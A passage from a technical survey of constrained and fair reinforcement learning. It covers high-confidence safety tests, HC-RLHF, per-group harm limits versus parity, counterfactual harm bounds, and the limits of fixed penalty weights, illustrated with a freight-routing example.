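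Much of this difficulty arises because the inequality does not use the fact that the outcome is yes or no. If the true rate of harm is $p$, the chance of no harm among $n$ people is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an exact upper bound on $p$ of $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. For 200 people the bound is about 1.5 per cent, so the small group passes easily. A group of 59 people with no cases of harm would be enough to pass.

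| People tested | Most cases that pass, Hoeffding | Most cases that pass, exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 377 | about 460 |
| 200 | fails even with none | 4 |

Even with the exact bound, a policy passes the small group's test only if its recorded harm rate there is at most 2 per cent, compared with about 4.6 per cent for the large group. A policy with a true rate of 3 per cent in both groups meets both limits. It will almost certainly pass the large group's test, but it will pass the small group's only 28 per cent of the time. Testing protects small groups from bad policies as reliably as it protects large ones, but it also blocks good policies more often because of the small groups' results.

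One reply is that skipping the test would not remove the uncertainty, and releasing the policy untested would leave 200 people exposed to a harm that nobody had ruled out. The designer can also collect extra records from the small group, because each group is tested separately and the samples need not match the groups' shares of the population. Testing by group and collecting extra records from a small group both require knowing who belongs to which group, and records of this are often missing.

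### Several groups and several attempts

If each of twenty independent 95 per cent confidence bounds has a 5 per cent chance of being too low, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one is. The standard remedy divides the allowed error probability $\delta$ by the number of groups $K$, which changes Hoeffding's margin to $\sqrt{\ln(K/\delta)/2n}$. For twenty groups, this widens the margin by a factor of 1.41, to 1.7 percentage points for 10,000 people and 12.2 for 200. Under the exact bound, it lowers the maximum number of recorded cases allowed in the group of 200 from four to two. The margin grows slowly with the number of groups because $K$ appears inside a logarithm.

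A designer deciding whether to release a single candidate does not need to divide the 5 per cent error rate among the twenty groups. Suppose the candidate breaks group 7's limit. It can be released only if group 7's bound is too low, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time, and testing the other groups cannot make release more likely. Dividing the error rate matters when the designer wants to publish all twenty bounds as jointly true.

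A designer who receives "no solution found", retrains and tests again on the same records gives a harmful policy another chance to pass by luck. If each test has a 5 per cent error probability, the probability of at least one error in twenty attempts may be far higher. The designer must either divide the 5 per cent among the attempts or reserve fresh data for each one.

### The reward lost by leaving room

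In the freight example, the best permitted policy harms each group by exactly 2, which is the limit, so it would fail a valid test at least 95 per cent of the time. To pass, a candidate must keep its harm to each group some margin below the limit.

Suppose the city has to measure the lost sleep and knows only that it is between 0 and 8 each night. With 1,000 independent nights of data, Hoeffding's margin is 0.31, so the recorded average must be at most 1.69. To pass each group's test with 95 per cent probability, the policy needs a second margin of the same size, which lowers the target for true harm to 1.38. It can then use routes A and B on about 17 per cent of nights each. The expected reward is 5.73, compared with 6.5 if the city knew the harms exactly. Collecting 10,000 nights of data would raise it to 6.26 but take 27 years.

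This calculation assumes that the nights come from the candidate policy, which has not been released yet. If the only records come from an older policy, the designer can reweight them, a method called importance sampling. Each recorded run counts in proportion to how much more often the new policy would produce its actions:

$$\hat J_g = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \left(\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}{\pi_0(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}\right) H_g^i,$$

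where $\pi_0$ is the old policy and $H_g^i$ is the harm to group $g$ in run $i$. If the old policy used route A on a tenth of nights and the new one would use it on a quarter, each night on A counts 2.5 times. The reweighted harm then ranges from 0 to 20, and the margin for 1,000 nights rises from 0.31 to 0.77. Over longer runs the factors multiply. Four nights in a row on A would count 39 times, so a few rare runs can dominate the estimate.

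Thomas and colleagues tested their Seldonian algorithm in a simulation of type 1 diabetes. The policy was a bolus calculator, which determines how much insulin a person should inject before a meal, and each run was one day. The limit required that a new policy not make low blood sugar more common than the old one did. For comparison, they built an algorithm without this safety constraint. It penalised low blood sugar in its reward and returned the policy that importance sampling predicted to be best. This algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. The user only had to supply a measure of how bad a day was and did not need to know which settings cause low blood sugar.

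### Testing a language model

A language model is easier to test before release, because the designer can put stored prompts to the candidate and score its answers without showing them to users. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use this to add a test to Safe RLHF, the constrained training method for chatbots. Their system, HC-RLHF, reserves some prompts for the test and trains on the rest, using a multiplier to enforce a deliberately pessimistic limit:

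$$\hat C + K\,\hat\sigma_C \le \tau, \qquad K = 4\,\frac{t_B}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_n}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\hat C$ and $\hat\sigma_C$ are the mean and standard deviation of the answers' costs, $\tau$ is the limit, $B$ is the number of answers in a training batch and $n$ is the number of test prompts. The values $t_B$ and $t_n$ come from Student's t-distribution and are about 1.3 for 90 per cent confidence and large samples. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment to add a safety margin, because training examines many candidates. The final test applies the ordinary bound, $\hat C + t_n\hat\sigma_C/\sqrt n$, to the reserved prompts.

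The probability of returning an unsafe model is provably at most $\delta$ if the average cost in the test sample follows a normal distribution. The normal distribution is a good approximation for large samples. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that depend on such approximations quasi-Seldonian.

The experiments used three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials with the smallest, at a permitted error probability of 10 per cent, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. Thirty independent trials without a failure would give an exact upper bound of 9.5 per cent on the failure rate, only just below the permitted 10 per cent, but these trials resampled the same data and so were not fully independent. Every candidate passed the test, so the experiment does not show how well the test rejects unsafe ones.

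In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues tightened the limit in steps, using 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. They ran each setting once. They also used GPT-4 to compare the two systems' answers to 100 new prompts. HC-RLHF won on helpfulness for 55 prompts and lost for 30. On harmlessness, it won for 46 and lost for 29. The rest were ties. The added caution therefore did not obviously make the model less useful.

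HC-RLHF has one limit, on the average score that a learned cost model gives across all prompts. A model that passes has a low average score, but that score may differ from the harm people suffer. Per-group limits would require a test on each group's prompts. A group that supplied 1 per cent of the 4,000 test prompts would have 40, and its margin would be about ten times as wide as the margin for the full set if the scores were equally spread.

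### What happens when nothing passes

When the algorithm returns "No solution found", some policy still remains in use. Chittepu and colleagues treat this outcome as safe by definition and suggest that the user might return to the base model. However, if the city already sends every lorry through group 2's district, a failed test leaves that policy in place and group 2 with a harm of 8. The guarantee doesn't cover this harm because it applies only to the algorithm's output.

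*Policy learning under constraint* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) describes PLUC, a method for learning medical treatment rules. It looks for the rule with the best health outcome whose rate of adverse events exceeds the rate without treatment by at most a set amount. PLUC divides the patient records into thirds. It uses the first third to estimate the effects of treatment and the second to produce 50 candidate rules with different penalty weights and degrees of smoothing. On the last third, it discards every rule whose 95 per cent upper bound on excess adverse events is above the limit, then chooses the remaining rule with the highest lower bound on benefit. If no rule passes, PLUC recommends never treating anyone.

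That fallback always meets the limit, because it causes no adverse events beyond the untreated rate. It may still be a bad choice for patients who would have benefited from treatment. A designer could avoid this problem by also limiting the harm of withholding treatment, though the fallback might then fail the test.

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues tested PLUC with a limit of 10 percentage points on simulated datasets of 3,000, 6,000 and 18,000 patients, using 50 datasets of each size. They then evaluated the chosen rules on a million more simulated patients. The rules consistently met the limit, and their benefits moved closer to the best achievable as the sample grew. BR-O, an earlier method that they could run only on the smallest samples, failed to converge in 33 of 50 runs in the main scenario. It sometimes achieved greater benefits by breaking the limit, though in another scenario it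 did better than PLUC while staying within the limit.

PLUC has a single overall limit and no groups. It tests 50 rules on the same records without adjusting its confidence levels for the number of tests. The rules resemble one another, so the error probability rises less than it would with 50 independent tests, but it can still exceed 5 per cent. The simulations suggest that the lack of adjustment mattered little here.

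### Keeping within the limits while learning

A test before release does not protect people from the trial runs that produce the data. To keep harm within the limits during those runs too, a system can be pessimistic about harm and optimistic about reward. In each episode it considers only policies that satisfy

$$\hat J_g(\pi) + b_g(\pi) \le d_g \;\text{ for every group } g,$$

where $b_g(\pi)$ is a margin for what it does not yet know. Among these it chooses the policy with the highest plausible reward, which encourages it to try promising actions that it has rarely used. The margin shrinks as data accumulate.

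If the city knows only that a lorry on route A or B harms the district it crosses by at most 16, it can use each route on an eighth of nights without risking an expected harm above 2, for a reward of 5.25. As measurements lower this bound towards the true harm of 8, the permitted share for each route rises towards a quarter and the reward towards 6.5.

*Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Satija, Lazaric and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee of this kind for limits on the gap between groups' returns. Both returns in a gap are unknown, so the algorithm has to allow for error in both. For each pair of groups, it subtracts the lowest plausible return of each group from the highest plausible return of the other, and accepts a policy only if both differences are within the limit. The paper shows that, with probability $1-\delta$, no episode breaks the limit. The total reward lost compared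 with the best permitted policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode tends to zero.

The algorithm needs a starting policy that is known to keep the gap strictly below the limit, and it uses that policy until it has enough data. Satija and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption, but point out that a system that knows nothing about its environment cannot rule out a violation in its first episode. Other methods have weaker guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, for example, guarantees only that violations vanish as the number of episodes grows.

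In a simulated lending problem, the starting policy granted every loan, which treated both groups alike but lost money on defaults. The algorithm learned a more profitable policy and almost never broke the limit, whether the disadvantaged group made up 10, 50 or 90 per cent of applicants. A version that treated its estimates as exact lost less reward while learning but broke the limit many times.

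The proof relies on very cautious margins. With two groups, ten credit scores and five decisions per episode, the formula multiplies the basic statistical uncertainty by 101. Reducing the correction for one decision to 0.1 would take more than a million observations of each combination of group, score, action and step. The method also requires a list of all states, so it does not apply directly to neural networks.

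*Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to systems with several tasks, such as a recommender that should serve groups equally well on both clicks and long-term use. In a small simulation with seven states, two groups had to swim up a river. The first task rewarded reaching the end, and the second rewarded passing a point on the way. Satija and colleagues' algorithm, trained on the first task, kept the gap between groups small on that task but broke the limit on the second. Song and colleagues' version had no significant violations on either. The earlier algorithm broke the second limit even though the tasks were closely related, so a designer should be wary of assuming that a limit on one measure of harm will restrain another.

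The guarantee did not hold with neural networks. In six experiments, each with two different simulated robots as the groups, Song and colleagues' method reduced the worst violation by 17 to 58 per cent compared with a version of the earlier algorithm that alternated between tasks, but never to zero.

### When the population changes

All these guarantees assume that the people tested resemble the people the system will serve. Suppose a policy harms 2 per cent of a group's younger members and 10 per cent of its older ones. If a fifth of the people tested are older, the group's rate is 3.6 per cent, and the policy will pass a test of the 5 per cent limit if the sample is large enough. If older people later make up half the group, the rate rises to 6 per cent and the policy breaks the limit, even though the test was correct.

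Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful chatbot prompts that were rare during training may become common, and that users may rephrase them to evade detection. More data from the original population would narrow the confidence bound but would not make it valid for the new population.

A designer who knows which mixtures are likely can test older and younger members separately. If both harm rates are below 5 per cent, the rate for any mixture of the two is also below 5 per cent, as long as neither rate changes. In this example, the policy would fail the test for older members before release. Separate tests require enough data for each subgroup, so the small-sample problem recurs within subgroups. The designer can also repeat the test on new records after release and withdraw the policy if it fails, although some people may already have been harmed by then.

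## Whether to limit harm itself or the gap between groups

Satija and colleagues' algorithm limits the gap between two groups' returns, not the harm to either, and much of the other research on fair reinforcement learning does the same. A parity constraint on harm requires

$$|J_g(\pi) - J_{g'}(\pi)| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every pair of groups } g, g',$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap the designer accepts. Under strict parity, $\varepsilon$ is zero. Each pair gives two inequalities that are linear in the occupancy measure, so the methods that handle harm limits also handle this constraint.

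Neither per-group harm limits nor strict parity implies the other. If two groups each have a harm limit of 2, a policy with harms of (6, 6) satisfies parity but breaks both limits, while a policy with harms of (0, 2) meets both limits but fails parity. Parity alone allows any amount of harm as long as it is equal across groups. The limits also restrict the gap, which cannot exceed 2 if harm is never negative.

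In the freight example, strict parity means using routes A and B equally often. The best such policy never uses the ring road and has a reward of 9 and harms of (4, 4). If the city adds a pooled limit of 2, the best policy is again the one with harms of (2, 2) and a reward of 6.5, but the city still has to choose an acceptable level of harm.

### Levelling down

A gap also closes when the better-off group loses and nobody gains, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose again that a third group lives beside the freight depot and loses 5 units of sleep whatever the lorries do. With limits of 2 for groups 1 and 2, the harms are (2, 2, 5). If the city instead allows no gap larger than 1, the only policy that qualifies uses A and B on half of the nights each, with harms of (4, 4, 5). Groups 1 and 2 each lose two more units of sleep, and the depot residents sleep no better. The reward rises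 from 6.5 to 9, so the objective does not penalise the change.

Per-group limits can never force this, because reducing a group's harm cannot break a limit. It can break a parity constraint.

### The case for parity

Parity between groups has a natural target of zero, whereas anyone who sets a harm limit of 2 has to justify that number. Some measurement errors also don't affect the gap between groups. If a monitor overstates everyone's lost sleep by one unit, the gap stays the same, but a policy that meets the harm limit may appear to break it.

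Relative position matters for goods that people compete for, such as jobs, school places and cheap credit. A group whose credit scores rise more slowly than everyone else's may find it harder to get cheap credit even as its scores improve. Unequal treatment can also itself be a harm.

Discrimination law often depends on comparisons between groups, which is another reason to limit the gap between them. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) links the fairness literature's focus on unequal failure rates to anti-discrimination law and theories of distributive justice. It contrasts this focus with research on ethical decision making, which tries to minimise harm by making systems follow rules. In the paper's example, a power company's system must sometimes cut off neighbourhoods, and a fairness audit could reveal that it does so more often where a particular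 demographic group lives. Per-group limits would not reveal this if every neighbourhood's outages stayed below its limit.

These are good reasons to measure the gap and sometimes to constrain it, but weaker reasons to drop the limits on harm, since a designer can limit both harm and the gap.

### Parity at every step

If parity is required only over a whole episode, a lender can favour one group in the first half and the other in the second. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, Deng and colleagues rule this out by requiring parity at every time step. They consider both demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups, and equal opportunity, which requires equal rates only among qualified applicants.

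Their algorithm estimates how applicants respond to decisions, adds a bonus for rarely encountered situations, and looks for the most rewarding policy whose estimated gaps are within a shrinking tolerance. Because the policy can use an applicant's score but not whether the applicant is qualified, the problem has quadratic constraints and is NP-hard in general, so the linear programme no longer suffices.

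Deng and colleagues prove bounds on the lost reward and the fairness violation that shrink roughly as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes, so halving the bounds takes about eight times as many episodes. The proof assumes that any state can follow any other and that the best policy gives every decision some minimum probability. The second assumption excludes a lender whose best policy is to always reject applicants with the lowest scores.

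They tested the algorithm on simulated loans based on American credit-score data for white and Black borrowers. A repaid loan from one group earned the lender nine times as much reward as a repaid loan from the other. At a given reward, the constraints left smaller gaps than a penalty on the squared gap did. A squared penalty is a weak baseline, though, because it has no kink at zero and so barely discourages small gaps.

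### When protection today does damage later

The experiment recorded the lender's reward and the gap in approvals, but not how the applicants fared afterwards. Equal approval can hurt a group if the loans themselves do damage. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards* (Blandin and Kash, 2024) simulates applicants with credit scores of 0, 1 or 2, who repay with probabilities of 25, 67 and 75 per cent. In one scenario, members of the disadvantaged group exhaust their savings to repay, so their score drops by one whether they repay or default. A borrower who starts with a score of 1 therefore has a 67 per cent chance of repaying the first loan but only a 25 per cent chance of repaying the next. In the other group, a borrower with a score of 1 who repays moves up to 2. Equal approvals would therefore widen the gap between the groups over time.

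The assumption is extreme, but the problem is well established. According to Blandin and Kash, Lydia Liu and colleagues showed in 2018 that fairness constraints on single decisions do not ensure long-run fairness, and Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that equal opportunity widened the gap under similar dynamics.

A limit on expected total harm can cover such effects if the harm signal records falling scores and the episode is long enough. The discount factor also matters, because a policy could meet its limit by postponing harm if the factor is low. Blandin and Kash use 1/2 in their two-step experiments, but over a longer episode that would reduce the weight of a harm ten steps away to about a thousandth. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that parity at each step doesn't solve the problem of groups' long-term well-being. They attribute the problem to a mismatch between that well-being and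 the institution's reward.

### Lenders' profits, applicants' scores and the no-harm principle

Blandin and Kash object that many methods measure fairness by the decision-maker's utility. A default costs a lender money and an applicant part of a credit score, and the two losses need not be proportional. They therefore give the applicants' scores a place of their own in the objective. Without discounting, and up to a constant, it is

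$$w_P\,\text{profit} + w_S\,(S_1 + S_2) - w_G\,|S_1 - S_2|,$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the two groups' total scores over an episode. They want to respect the "no-harm" principle, which forbids lowering a group's scores for the sake of equality when no other group gains. Formally, they count a group as harmed if its expected total score is lower than under the policy that maximises profit alone.

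Setting $w_S = w_G$ provably protects the disadvantaged group. Because $S_1 + S_2 - |S_1 - S_2|$ equals twice the smaller of the two scores, the objective becomes profit plus a multiple of the lower score. The policy that maximises this objective cannot earn more profit than the profit-maximising policy, so its lower score must be at least as high. Both groups therefore score at least as high as the disadvantaged group would have under the profit-maximising policy, although the advantaged group may score lower than it would have under that policy.

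The proof uses the gap between expected scores, whereas the reward appears to use the gap in each run. The two agree if the same group is ahead in every run. If the lead changes between runs, the reward favours a high average of each run's lower score, and the guarantee can fail.

Blandin and Kash compared this objective with a parity constraint, under which the lender maximised profit while keeping the gap in scores between initially qualified applicants below 0.05. In all three scenarios, the constraint lowered both groups' average scores compared with maximising profit alone. Where loans hurt the disadvantaged group, the constrained lender made poor decisions about the advantaged group until its scores fell enough to meet the constraint. In another scenario, maximising profit alone would have left the groups equal, but the constraint made them unequal overall because it ignored unqualified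 applicants. Giving equal weight to profit, scores and the gap raised both groups' scores in every scenario but reduced profit somewhat.

Blandin and Kash designed the scenarios, and each episode had only two loan decisions, so the results show that levelling down can happen but not how often. Blandin and Kash see the same weakness in Satija and colleagues' algorithm. Keeping each group's score above a minimum, which is another form of per-group limit, would also have prevented these losses.

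### Choosing a baseline for harm

Blandin and Kash measure harm against a profit-maximising policy. The harms in the freight example are measured against a fixed outcome, a quiet night. A designer can also use the status quo as the baseline and limit how much worse each group may fare than under the current policy $\pi_0$:

$$J_g(\pi) - J_g(\pi_0) \le d_g.$$

Thomas and colleagues' diabetes experiment used a limit of this kind, which allowed no increase in low blood sugar. Since $J_g(\pi_0)$ is constant, such a limit is an ordinary harm limit with a different threshold.

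The choice of baseline can determine which groups the limits protect. Suppose the city already sends every lorry along route A, with harms of (0, 8). If no group may become worse off, the best permitted policy is to keep using A. Moving to harms of (2, 2) would reduce group 2's harm by 6 units but break group 1's limit. The status quo is therefore a good baseline only if people can accept the present distribution of harm.

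A third baseline is what would have happened to the same person under another action. This counterfactual definition of harm can reveal losses that a group average hides. If a new policy makes half of a group better off and the other half worse off by the same amount, the average stays the same even though half of the members are harmed.

### Why outcome data do not reveal counterfactual harm

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, so a trial can show how many people recover under each option but not which of them would have recovered under both.

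Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, discuss an example by Mueller and Pearl in which a treatment reduces deaths by 28 percentage points among both women and men. It harms no women, but among men it saves 49 per cent and kills 21 per cent who would otherwise have survived. Survival rates of 21 per cent without treatment and 49 per cent with it would fit both cases. Mueller and Pearl use a second, non-experimental dataset to tell the cases apart, but Scauda and colleagues note that data rarely distinguish them in practice.

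Outcome data do set bounds. If a share $p_0$ of people do well without the treatment and a share $p_1$ do well with it, then

$$\max(0,\, p_0 - p_1) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \min(p_0,\, 1 - p_1).$$

These are Fréchet bounds, which hold for every pairing of the two outcomes. The people harmed are those who would do well without the treatment and badly with it, so their share cannot exceed the share who would do well without it or the share who would do badly with it. This gives the upper bound. For the survival rates above, the range is 0 to 21 per cent. A larger trial measures $p_0$ and $p_1$ more precisely but does not close this range.

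### Limiting the worst case

Scauda and colleagues therefore limit the highest expected harm consistent with the data. Starting from the current policy, they look for the change that most improves the average outcome while keeping this worst-case harm at or below a limit $B$. When outcomes are simply good or bad, the designer can solve this problem by ranking each set of people on their average gain from the best treatment divided by their worst-case harm. The designer then moves people to that treatment, highest-ranked first, until worst-case harm reaches the limit.

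Their numerical example has two types of patient, called P and Q here, and three treatments. The table leaves out patients who already receive the best treatment for their type.

| Patients and current treatment | Success now | Success on best treatment | Worst-case harm | Gain divided by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, treatment 0 | 15% | 65% | 15% | 3.3 |
| P, treatment 2 | 20% | 65% | 20% | 2.25 |
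| Q, treatment 0 | 55% | 95% | 5% | 8 |
| Q, treatment 1 | 65% | 95% | 5% | 6 |

Ranking by average gain would put both sets of P patients first, but the harm-aware ranking puts them last. Suppose the six combinations of type and treatment are equally common and at most 2.5 per cent of all patients may suffer harm in the worst case. The limit then allows every Q patient to change treatment, but only a third of the P patients on treatment 0. The rest keep a 15 per cent chance of success when they could have had 65 per cent, because the limit covers the harm that a change might cause but not the benefit that patients miss without it.

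The result also depends on whether we assume that patients who do well on one treatment are at least as likely as others to do well on another, which nobody can test. Under that assumption, the upper bound falls to $p_0(1-p_1)$, and the same limit would cover all the P patients on treatment 0 and just over half of those on treatment 2.

Scauda and colleagues use a pooled limit. With a separate $B$ for each group, the designer would rank patients within each group instead.

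### Pricing counterfactual harm

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends the idea to sequences of decisions, but with a penalty instead of a limit. In its opening example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives a total outcome of 30, but in half of the cases it does worse than medication would have. Using medication at the second stage lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

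At each step, their method subtracts $\beta$ times the estimated probability that the chosen action $a$ gives a worse outcome than a reference action $a'$. To estimate that probability, Li and colleagues assume a pattern of dependence between the two outcomes, called a copula. With a Gaussian copula and normally distributed outcomes, the harm rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(a') - r(a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{a'}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right),$$

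where $r$ is an action's average outcome, $\sigma$ its standard deviation, $\rho$ the correlation between the outcomes and $\Phi$ the normal distribution function. All of these depend on the patient's state.

Because $\rho$ cannot be estimated from data, Li and colleagues recommend trying several values. If an action is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1, the harm rate is 24 per cent for $\rho = 0$ and 16 per cent for $\rho = 0.5$. Varying $\rho$ doesn't cover the worst case, however, because the harm rate reaches at most 31 per cent, at $\rho = -1$, while general bounds that allow any dependence permit up to 62 per cent.

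Li and colleagues also bound the difference between the learned policy's harm and that of the best policy for the penalised objective:

$$\frac{2(C+1)}{1-\gamma}\big((1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{R}_n\big)^{\alpha/(\alpha+1)}.$$

$\mathcal{R}_n$ bounds the learned policy's shortfall on the penalised objective. It combines errors in estimating harm, errors in estimating the value of actions, and a remainder from the starting values. The constants $C$ and $\alpha$ describe how often the two best actions are nearly tied, and a high $\alpha$ means that near-ties are rare. With $\alpha = 1$, reducing $\mathcal{R}_n$ a hundredfold tightens the harm bound only tenfold. The theorem cannot replace a harm limit, because if $\beta$ is too low, the learned policy can closely match a best policy that does a great deal of harm.

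They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four treatment combinations. The ranges below cover $\rho$ values of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Historical treatment | 3.35 | 0.383 |
| No penalty | 6.06 | 0.268 |
| Penalty, β = 3 | 5.32–5.70 | 0.122–0.130 |
| Penalty, β = 5 | 5.09–5.25 | 0.081–0.113 |
| Penalty, β = 7 | 4.90–5.10 | 0.065–0.077 |

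With $\beta$ at 5 or 7, outcomes were 13 to 19 per cent lower than without a penalty, although Li and colleagues call them comparable. The harm rates are also estimates from the model. For the policy without a penalty, the reported rate is 0.268 at every value of $\rho$, but the formula implies that it should change with $\rho$. The evaluation therefore seems to have used a single value of $\rho$. If so, it did not test how sensitive the harm estimates are to $\rho$.

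## Whether any fixed penalty can do the work of a limit

Li and colleagues' penalty sets no limit on harm, so the harm that remains depends on the weight $\beta$. Ramirez and colleagues claim that on some problems no fixed weight produces the same policy as a limit, while Paternain and colleagues observe that weights and limits give the same set of best trade-offs. Both are right, but their claims apply to different problems. A fixed weight can fail because the correct value gives good and bad policies the same penalised score, or because no correct value exists.

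### Correct weights that leave a tie

In the freight example with a plain penalty on harm, a night on route A scores $10 - 8w_2$, a night on route B scores $8 - 8w_1$, and a night on the ring road scores 4. The city wants the policy that the limits of 2 would give, which chooses A and B with probability 1/4 each and the ring road with probability 1/2.

| Weights for groups 1 and 2 | Scores of A, B, C | Optimal policy | Harm to groups 1 and 2 |
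|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.70 | 4.4, 4, 4 | A every night | (0, 8) |
| 0.45, 0.75 | 4, 4.4, 4 | B every night | (8, 0) |
| 0.80, 0.80 | 3.6, 1.6, 4 | C every night | (0, 0) |
| 0.50, 0.75 | 4, 4, 4 | any policy | up to 8 for either group |

A policy that uses all three routes can be optimal only if all three have the same score, which happens only at weights of 0.5 and 0.75, the best multipliers for the two limits. At those weights the permitted mixture is optimal, but sending every lorry past group 2 is also optimal. If either weight is off by a thousandth, the mixture is no longer optimal.

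Szepesvári points out that once the penalty weights are fixed, the penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic policy is optimal. If every deterministic policy either violates the limits or does worse than the best permitted policy, that optimal policy doesn't solve the constrained problem. He calls the belief that the best weights reduce a constrained problem to an ordinary one the "scalarization fallacy". The constrained solution does maximise the penalised reward at those weights, but whenever it has to randomise, infinitely many other policies also maximise it.

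He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice can expect to break even with any strategy, including rock every time. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. She can prevent him from gaining an advantage only by playing the even mixture herself. In the freight example, every policy has a Lagrangian of 6.5 at the best multipliers. If the city uses route A every night, raising group 2's multiplier by 0.1 lowers the Lagrangian by 0.6. Under the permitted mixture, both harms equal their limits, so changing the multipliers has no effect on the Lagrangian.

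*The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) describes the same mismatch in systems that decide which measurements to take before making a prediction. The policy it derives from a fixed penalty is deterministic, but a randomised policy achieves the best result under a limit on expected cost. The wrong penalty still gives a valid upper bound on that result. In the freight example, weights of 0.8 give an upper bound of 7.2 on what any permitted policy can earn, and the true maximum is 6.5.

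More limits make ties harder to arrange. If $r$ binding limits require a mixture of $r+1$ deterministic policies, the penalty weights must satisfy $r$ equations exactly to give all of those policies the same score.

How much this matters in practice depends on how much harm changes when one deterministic policy replaces another. The freight example is an extreme case because every night is identical. If loads varied widely in value, only the most valuable ones would go through the districts under a penalty for lost sleep, and harm would fall gradually as the penalty rose. A suitable penalty could then bring harm close to the limit without randomising.

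### Other fixed rewards

In the freight example, replacing $r - \sum_g w_g h_g$ with another reward does not help if the new reward also depends only on tonight's route. A mixture of all three routes is optimal only if the designer gives them equal scores, and then every policy is optimal.

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, study a larger family of problems, in which the objective is to minimise any convex function of the occupancy measure. The family includes CMDPs and the problem of spreading visits as evenly as possible over states and actions. They prove that for some of these problems, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies. They therefore change the reward in every round of training, as multipliers do. The average of the resulting occupancy measures then approaches the solution, and for suitable algorithms the error shrinks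 as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) looks for rewards that rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. It proves that if any fixed reward reproduces a ranking based on the expected totals of several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards does too. One ranking it considers puts all policies that meet a harm limit above those that break it, and orders the former by reward and the latter by harm. No fixed reward reproduces this ranking except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the limit. Worst-group objectives have the same problem unless one group does worst under every policy.

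These results do not rule out every use of a fixed reward. Skalse and Abate note that every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. If the best permitted policy is of this kind, a designer could therefore reward its actions directly, but would first have to solve the constrained problem to find it.

### The monitoring problem

Ties also occur in problems with several states. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe an agent that moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. These requirements are minimums, but a limit on how long each region goes unattended would have the same effect.

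Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. Now suppose the agent earns 1 for time at the base and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for time in the two regions. If both weights are below 1, the agent maximises its reward by returning to base as often as it can, so it spends half its time there and too little in the regions. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays in the region with that weight forever. If both weights equal 1, every place earns the same and every policy is optimal.

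This example contradicts the paper's initial conclusion that a constrained problem is harder only because the multipliers have to be found. When the duality gap is zero, the multipliers give the correct value of the best reward, but they may not identify a policy that achieves it. They do identify one when only one policy maximises the penalised reward.

### Multipliers that keep moving after deployment

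Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by adding the current multipliers to the state that the policy receives as input. During training, the system uses ordinary reinforcement learning to learn the best policy for each of many different multipliers. After deployment, the multipliers start at zero, and the system updates them in the usual way after each batch of steps for as long as it operates.

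In the monitoring problem, a region's multiplier grows while the agent neglects it. When the multiplier passes 1 and exceeds the other region's, the agent goes there and stays until the multipliers change enough to send it elsewhere. No single policy in this sequence meets the requirements, but switching between them does. The multipliers act as a memory of how much monitoring each region still needs. A fixed patrol that repeats the sequence base, region 1, region 1, base, region 2, region 2 would also meet the requirements without randomising, but it needs memory too.

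The paper proves that, with probability one, the long-run averages meet every requirement. The average reward falls short of the best by an amount that shrinks as the multiplier updates get smaller. The proof assumes the Slater condition, bounded signals, and batches of steps that each give an unbiased estimate of the current policy's averages.

In a larger simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions, respectively. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The task had no other reward to maximise, so the experiment does not show how much reward the method loses.

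This remedy requires the city to keep measuring sleep after deployment, because the multipliers are adjusted using only those measurements. It also limits only long-run average harm, so a group may suffer for some time before its multiplier rises enough to change the policy.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, put the memory in the state but keep the reward function fixed. For one group with limit $d$, the state includes a running balance $z$, which grows by $h - d$ at each step. The system receives

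$$r(s,a) + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z'),$$

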